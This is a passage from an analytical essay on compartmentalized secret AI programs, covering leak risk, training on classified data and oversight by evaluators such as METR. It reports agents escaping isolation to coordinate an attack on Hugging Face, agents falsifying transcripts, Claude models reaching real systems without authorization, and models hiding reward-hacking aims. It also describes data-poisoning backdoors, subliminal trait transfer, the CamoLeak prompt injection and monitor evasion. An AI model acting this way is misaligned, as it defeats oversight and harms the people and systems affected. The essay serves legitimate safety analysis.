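A shared assistant is also a convenient target. In 2025 researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and access keys from private repositories by hiding instructions in text the assistant read. In the earlier example of four compartments with 50 researchers each, the whole secret had a 0.24% chance of leaking in a year. A shared assistant with a 1% annual chance of exposing everything would raise that to about 1.2%.

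Whoever runs the assistant receives a piece of the user's code with every request. If one performer supplied the assistant to all the others, that performer could collect their parts even if no one had appointed it integrator.

### Training on secrets

Training a model on files incorporates their contents into its weights, while letting it search them does not. Until 2026, the Pentagon had let models read classified documents but not train on them. Early that year, MIT Technology Review reported that the department was discussing whether to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centers, and the department would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would rarely see the data, and only with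 clearance.

These conditions would protect the data from the public and mostly from the companies, but not from other people in the department. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, objected that if the whole department used one such model, staff could learn things from it that they weren't cleared to know.

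Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives an example in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. But if the analyst's AI assistant had been trained on those reports, the analyst could ask it for the sources' real names. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. He has a commercial interest in the argument, because his company, Unstructured, prepares files for systems that avoid this kind of training, but Mehta makes much the same point.

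German also writes that the right prompts could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training. That probably overstates the risk of word-for-word copying, which was rare in the FlexOlmo tests. But a spy looking for a name doesn't need the report's exact wording. Unlike deleting a folder, removing one compartment's facts from the weights is also hard for the developer.

Training the model on less limits what it knows, but may also leave it of little use. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls this a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but a model fed too little can't do its job. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, argues for training by comparing a general model to a brilliant new graduate who "doesn't know our secrets" and doesn't speak the profession's language.

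AFCEA's training plan begins with unclassified military material, which teaches the model skills such as structuring a brief. The Pentagon also planned to try unclassified data first, including commercial satellite images. A program could therefore teach a model the language and formats from unclassified material and let it look up classified information when a task requires it.

That may work better for intelligence reports than for AI research. Training a model on the records of thousands of failed experiments might make it better at predicting which ideas will work, and letting it read a few of those records at a time may not help nearly as much. RAND's framework requires companies, from level 2 onward, to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary.

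### Agents that pass things on

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can also move information between compartments by cooperating. Suppose an agent working for SUMMIT asks one in ALPINE to test a mix of data. The ALPINE agent runs the test and returns the results file, which also lists every setting in the secret recipe. Both agents did what their users wanted, but nobody removed the settings, which SUMMIT wasn't supposed to get.

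Separating the agents may not be enough to prevent this. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it had meant to isolate from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

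The incident undermines the assumption that separate workers leak independently, which calculations of leak risk across compartments rely on. Four hundred agents in four compartments may all be copies of one model, with the same weaknesses and the same tendency to look for help. The incident did not test compartments for secret research, and it doesn't show how often agents would cross a well-built boundary. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

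### What stronger boundaries cost

Giving each compartment its own model is the simplest remedy. A model trained only on ALPINE's files can't reveal SUMMIT's. But some people are cleared for several compartments, and each combination needs a different model. Four compartments allow 15 combinations and ten allow 1,023, although a real program would use only a few of them. It might be cheaper to train one removable module per compartment, like FlexOlmo's experts, and have software load only the modules a user is cleared for. Nobody has established that this would work for frontier models.

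A program can also keep secrets out of training altogether, store the documents in a library outside the model, and check access when the model looks something up. When the Iraq analyst asks a question, the system searches only the documents the analyst may read and gives the model the question along with the passages closest to it in meaning. The model can't reveal the reports on China because it never received them. Such secure systems often erase the exchange when the session ends.

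An agent's answers need access rules too. If an agent combines files from ALPINE and SUMMIT, only people cleared for both should see the result. Over a long project, the agent's notes would pick up one restriction after another, until hardly anyone would be allowed to read them. Starting a new session for each task avoids this, but the agent then loses whatever it worked out in earlier sessions.

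At level 4, RAND's framework allows developers who work with sensitive insights to use only local coding assistants, not outside cloud ones, and has compartments share as few databases and services as possible. Restrictions on assistants can slow work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed US official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. On the government systems, the official couldn't build agents or connect the assistant to email. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns a restricted government platform rather than a good local model. A frontier lab would lose much less because it can run its own best model in its own building.

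Most performers in a divided program have no such model. If the program gave each of them a local copy of a strong one, their questions would stay private, but every performer would hold the weights of a capable model. The rule that best protects each compartment's insights could therefore defeat the program's purpose. Running the assistant on protected chips would help, except against a performer willing to open the machines. The program could also give performers a weaker assistant and accept slower work.

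Logging, which RAND's framework requires between compartments from level 3 onward, interferes least with the work, but logging agents produces an enormous amount of material. METR's investigation involved about 1,300 very long transcripts and roughly $400,000 worth of model time. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so agents shouldn't be able to alter the logs. A central log of every question and answer would put every compartment's secrets in one file, so each compartment would have to keep its own full log and send the central monitors only the time, size and destination of each transfer.

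### Fewer people who know

AI labor could also make compartments much safer by reducing the number of people in them. Suppose models did enough of the work that each of the four compartments needed 10 researchers instead of 50. The chance that some part leaks in a year would fall from 63% to 18%, and the chance of losing all four parts would fall from 0.24% to less than 0.001%. But if the compartments shared the assistant with a 1% risk, the chance of losing all four parts would stay at about 1%, no matter how few researchers they had.

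Agents can also leave a compartment without taking anything with them. A researcher who moves from ALPINE to SUMMIT still remembers the recipe, which is why RAND suggests cooling-off periods. An agent can work in ALPINE in the morning and SUMMIT in the afternoon, provided the program erases the first session and doesn't train the model on it. A single session could even read both compartments' files, report only whether two techniques conflict, and then be erased, so that no person would have to read both sets. While that session ran, however, the program would again have an assistant with everyone's files, and an attacker who controlled it could take both secrets.

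A program can give an agent exactly the files its task requires, whereas a new employee often gets access to a whole compartment. Someone still has to choose the files, and in research nobody can reliably predict which ones will matter. In the Silo-Bench tests, teams of agents with divided data did much worse than one agent with all of it, which suggests that narrow access would reduce agents' performance too.

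Evidence that AI reduces the number of people with access to secrets is harder to find than evidence that organizations are using it. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, more than 1.3 million people deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. These figures show that agents can spread quickly through a huge bureaucracy, but not that the bureaucracy needs fewer cleared people. One official did four hours' work in 20 minutes. If that were typical, one cleared person could replace twelve, but a single anecdote is too little evidence for a program to base its staffing on.

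Models could also write the sanitized summaries that pass between compartments, such as the one Chen got from ALPINE. A Pentagon pilot is testing AI on a similar judgment about how secret a piece of information is. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the department six months to start a small trial of a system the Air Force had developed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's authoritative reference for original classification decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the rollout in late November.

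The people now doing this work don't set a very high standard. An August notice to industry described hundreds of officials using outdated tools, with high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce such mistakes but also make them faster. If people write 500 summaries a year and reveal too much in 1% of them, they cause five leaks. A model that reveals too much in only 0.2% of its summaries but writes 10,000 would cause 20.

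Summaries that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Wallin warned that an adversary could work out a secret from separately released pieces, and more summaries would supply more pieces. An article on the legal site Lawfare points out that language models are built to infer missing text, including redacted words. An adversary could therefore use one model to guess what another had left out.

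Having a second model check the summaries would help only if that model were reliable. METR described the agents that helped it read OpenAI's transcripts as "often-unreliable". The program could instead have more than one person review each summary, as RAND's level 5 requires for data that moves between isolated compartments. But then the number of questions the program could answer would again depend on how many cleared people had time to read.

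## Safety oversight when no one sees the whole system

Dividing a secret can keep people from noticing a danger in their own work. During the Manhattan Project, workers at Oak Ridge were preparing to handle enriched uranium in ways that could start a chain reaction, because nobody had told them the physics. The best-known account is the physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring uranium-235 despite instructions from Los Alamos, so Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going there to see why. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè eventually went.

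At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, and they said they would. "Won't it explode?" he asked. According to Feynman, the Army first reacted by saying it should never have let any information reach these people, because now they were upset.

The Army had considered the risk. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. By Feynman's rough figure, a hundredth as much uranium in solution is enough for a reaction whose radiation could kill people nearby.

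Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe amounts and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found things worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons might pass through it. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow the rules unless they understood how it all worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers designed the new plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous buildup.

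This is the recollection of one participant, who loved a good story and told this one about thirty years later. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety, but it does not confirm the conversations or how close the plant came to an accident. The hazard was real, though. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

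Feynman also recalls that the young soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos worked much faster after they learned what their numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. In the next three months they finished nine, and they invented a way to correct an error without redoing the whole calculation. Feynman had also replaced a distracted manager, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to telling the soldiers what the work was for.

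### What a reviewer has to see

A safety reviewer for an AI model needs several kinds of evidence, and a divided program would keep them in different places.

| Evidence | What a reviewer can learn from it | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether someone planted harmful material | Data performers |
| Training history | Which stage produced a bad behavior | Pretraining and post-training performers |
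| Final model | What it can do, and whether a fault recurs | Integrator |
| Internal use | How the model behaves in real work | Every performer that uses it |
| Incidents | Whether a fault has appeared before | The performer where each one happened |

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR said outside investigators would have to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. They would also try to trace the behavior to particular reinforcement learning runs. METR thought a full investigation of a single company could take weeks or months. In a divided program, investigators might have to go to a different performer for each of these steps.

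The evidence also has to fit into one argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims at odds with their developers' intentions) that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, the particular training processes and tests of the finished models. It also argues that even if they did, monitoring and restrictions on internal use would probably prevent a catastrophe. A reviewer with access only to the evaluation compartment could check the tests but would have to trust others about the rest.

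Access to training data can determine whether a reviewer finds a problem. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described an exercise in which they trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover that aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but that team had about as much access as a tester would have if the program kept data and weights in closed compartments.

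Other faults arise where two organizations' work connects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same partner. The models had been led to expect a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. Someone who examined only the model would have missed the misconfiguration.

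Anthropic nearly missed the fourth incident, from January, too. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could do this because it held all the records. In a divided program, someone would need the right to collect them from every performer.

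### Harm in ordinary-looking data

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears when a model encounters a trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data with documents that pair the trigger with the behavior. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), however, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size tested to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In the main experiments, the team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In the largest dataset, the poisoned documents made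 up one or two tokens in every million. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning.

If a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset, then dividing the data among many suppliers doesn't stop any one of them from planting one. Suppose a hundred suppliers each provide 1% of a 20-trillion-token dataset. Each delivers 200 billion tokens, or about 200 million documents of 1,000 tokens, so any of the hundred could plant a backdoor, and adding suppliers gives a spy more places to try. A reviewer would need a record of who supplied each document, and permission to read it.

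A frontier model might take more than 250 documents to backdoor. The largest model in the experiments was far smaller, and gibberish is an easy behavior to teach. Making a model write subtly faulty code only for certain customers might take many more documents. The attacker also has to get the documents past the program's filters, and later training might weaken the backdoor.

A reviewer might read every document and still miss a problem. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

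In a repeat of the experiment, the teacher gave harmful advice, and numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. This teacher's students gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of an ordinary teacher.

The explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's training changed its weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training examples changes when each weight changes, so the teacher's outputs have shifted by J · Δ_T. A small training step that moves the student toward those outputs (using squared error as the loss and a step size η) changes its weights by

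Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

Multiplying the two changes together shows how far they point in the same direction:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · |J · Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves partly toward it. This is true even if the examples have nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different weights, the student has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds. Traits also generally failed to pass between unrelated models in the experiments.

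That condition limits the danger in general, but a divided program would often meet it. FlexOlmo's contributors, for instance, all start from the same public model. If one contributor used its version to write practice problems for another's, the problems could pass on a trait that neither had noticed. The inspector would need to know which model wrote the problems, and strict compartmentalization might hide that. However, the experiments trained students on a single teacher's data, and the effect could be much weaker when that data is only part of a large mixture.

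### What METR could tell from the outside

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how a reviewer's conclusions depend on access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

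Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public version would have been too reassured. Their own access was also limited. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions and they didn't change any conclusions.

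An evaluator who sees only sanitized summaries from other compartments would be in much the same position as the public. A summary was enough to answer Dr. Chen's question, but it is less useful for judging whether the people who wrote it did their job.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that a model automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR found the survey behind the report too small and badly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

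By November METR had much deeper access, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. But METR reported in its accompanying assessment that much of the private evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it too.

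Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check METR's interpretation. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She also points out that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly through public documents, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult.

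A secret program would have to give up most of these benefits. It could at least copy the part of METR's agreement with Anthropic that lets METR disclose whether redacted evidence affected its findings. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

### Overseers cleared for every compartment

One remedy is to let a few people see everything. Anthropic began something similar in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

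Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which appeared before the six evaluators had started. He argues that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic agrees in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity, but that doesn't give them a bank examiner's legal powers. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

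Gyges is right about authority, at least for a government program. Overseers whom the program's manager can dismiss may end up no better placed than the analyst who foresaw the A-12's overrun. Overseers should have fixed terms and answer to someone outside the program, and no performer should be able to remove them or refuse them entry.

A few skilled reviewers can find many problems. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had similar success at OpenAI in October. A single body can also examine competitors that would never show each other their files. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with all four companies taking part.

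A few people can't read every record. In Anthropic's large search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people working full time would need about 13 years to spend one minute on each, so Anthropic had Claude read them. A divided program could do the same, but the model would then have access to every compartment's records, and someone would have to check that it wasn't missing or hiding anything.

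A lack of expertise can also limit oversight. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that reviewers need skills suited to the system they are reviewing, and that reproducing a test may require the weights. She also warned that testing a model without its surrounding software can give misleading results, because better software may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Overseers may therefore need the integrator's complete system as well as every performer's records.

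This access makes evaluators worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

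In the earlier example of 200 researchers in four compartments, adding six overseers who know everything would raise the yearly risk of losing the whole secret from 0.24% to 3.2%, if each overseer is as likely to leak as a researcher. Clearing each overseer for only two compartments would reduce that risk to about 0.4%, and six people could still cover all six pairs of compartments. These overseers would be well placed to notice a danger like the one at Oak Ridge, where the people who understood the physics and the people who had the tanks were at different sites. They could miss a fault that involves three compartments, so the program might also want one or two people with full access.

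### Whistleblowers

Overseers can't see everything, so a program also depends on employees to report what they see. Suppose Chen's managers in SUMMIT tell her to delete the records of where a dataset came from. They may be hiding a mistake, or there may be a good reason known only to ALPINE's researchers, whom she isn't allowed to ask. To report the instruction, she has to find someone who may legally hear about SUMMIT, and that person may also need access to ALPINE to judge whether the instruction was justified.

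She would also find it hard to stay anonymous. If only eight people knew about the order, her managers would have few people to suspect. The hidden markers that let a company trace a leaked summary could also identify an employee who gave that summary to an investigator.

Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of a US intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" about classified work to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. An AI program outside those agencies would need its own version of this process, with staff already cleared for the relevant compartments. Otherwise a complaint could wait months for staff to get access.

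California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't help someone who cleaned data for an outside supplier.

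Groves had a rule that anyone could telephone him about a possible delay. A program could also give every employee the right to call a cleared overseer about a possible danger, without going through a manager or first proving the case. Many calls would be false alarms because the callers would know so little, and these would take up the overseers' time. But a mistaken call is much easier to correct than a danger that nobody reports.

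### How compartments can make a model safer

The same barriers that hinder reviewers also limit how much damage one person can do. A dishonest employee in SUMMIT can corrupt the data but can't alter ALPINE's training code or switch off the evaluators' monitoring. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor and hide the evidence may need accomplices in other compartments, while in an open project one person with broad access might do both alone.

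Barriers can also restrict a misaligned model. An agent that can open only the files for its task has fewer chances to copy weights or interfere with the training of its successor. Anthropic's Risk Report lists weight security, sandboxes (closed environments for running code) and filters that block dangerous actions among the company's protections. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the separation meant for them, which is a reason to strengthen and test barriers rather than abandon them.

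Separate teams can also check each other. A second data company has no reason to protect the first one's reputation, and people who didn't build a monitoring system may notice flaws that its builders missed, as METR's staff did. But they need permission to look. Segrè, who came from a separate team, saw the danger only once he was inside the plant.

The strongest safety argument for compartments is that a post-training performer that never sees the evaluators' questions can't train the model on them, even by accident. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A program should also keep descriptions of its monitoring out of the training data, since a model that has read them might learn how to avoid detection.

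These barriers can be one-way. Evaluators could read the training records while trainers had no access to the evaluation files, so the program would gain the secrecy without blinding its reviewers. The drawback is that when a model fails a test, the trainers need examples to fix the fault, and the evaluators have to replace any test question the trainers see.
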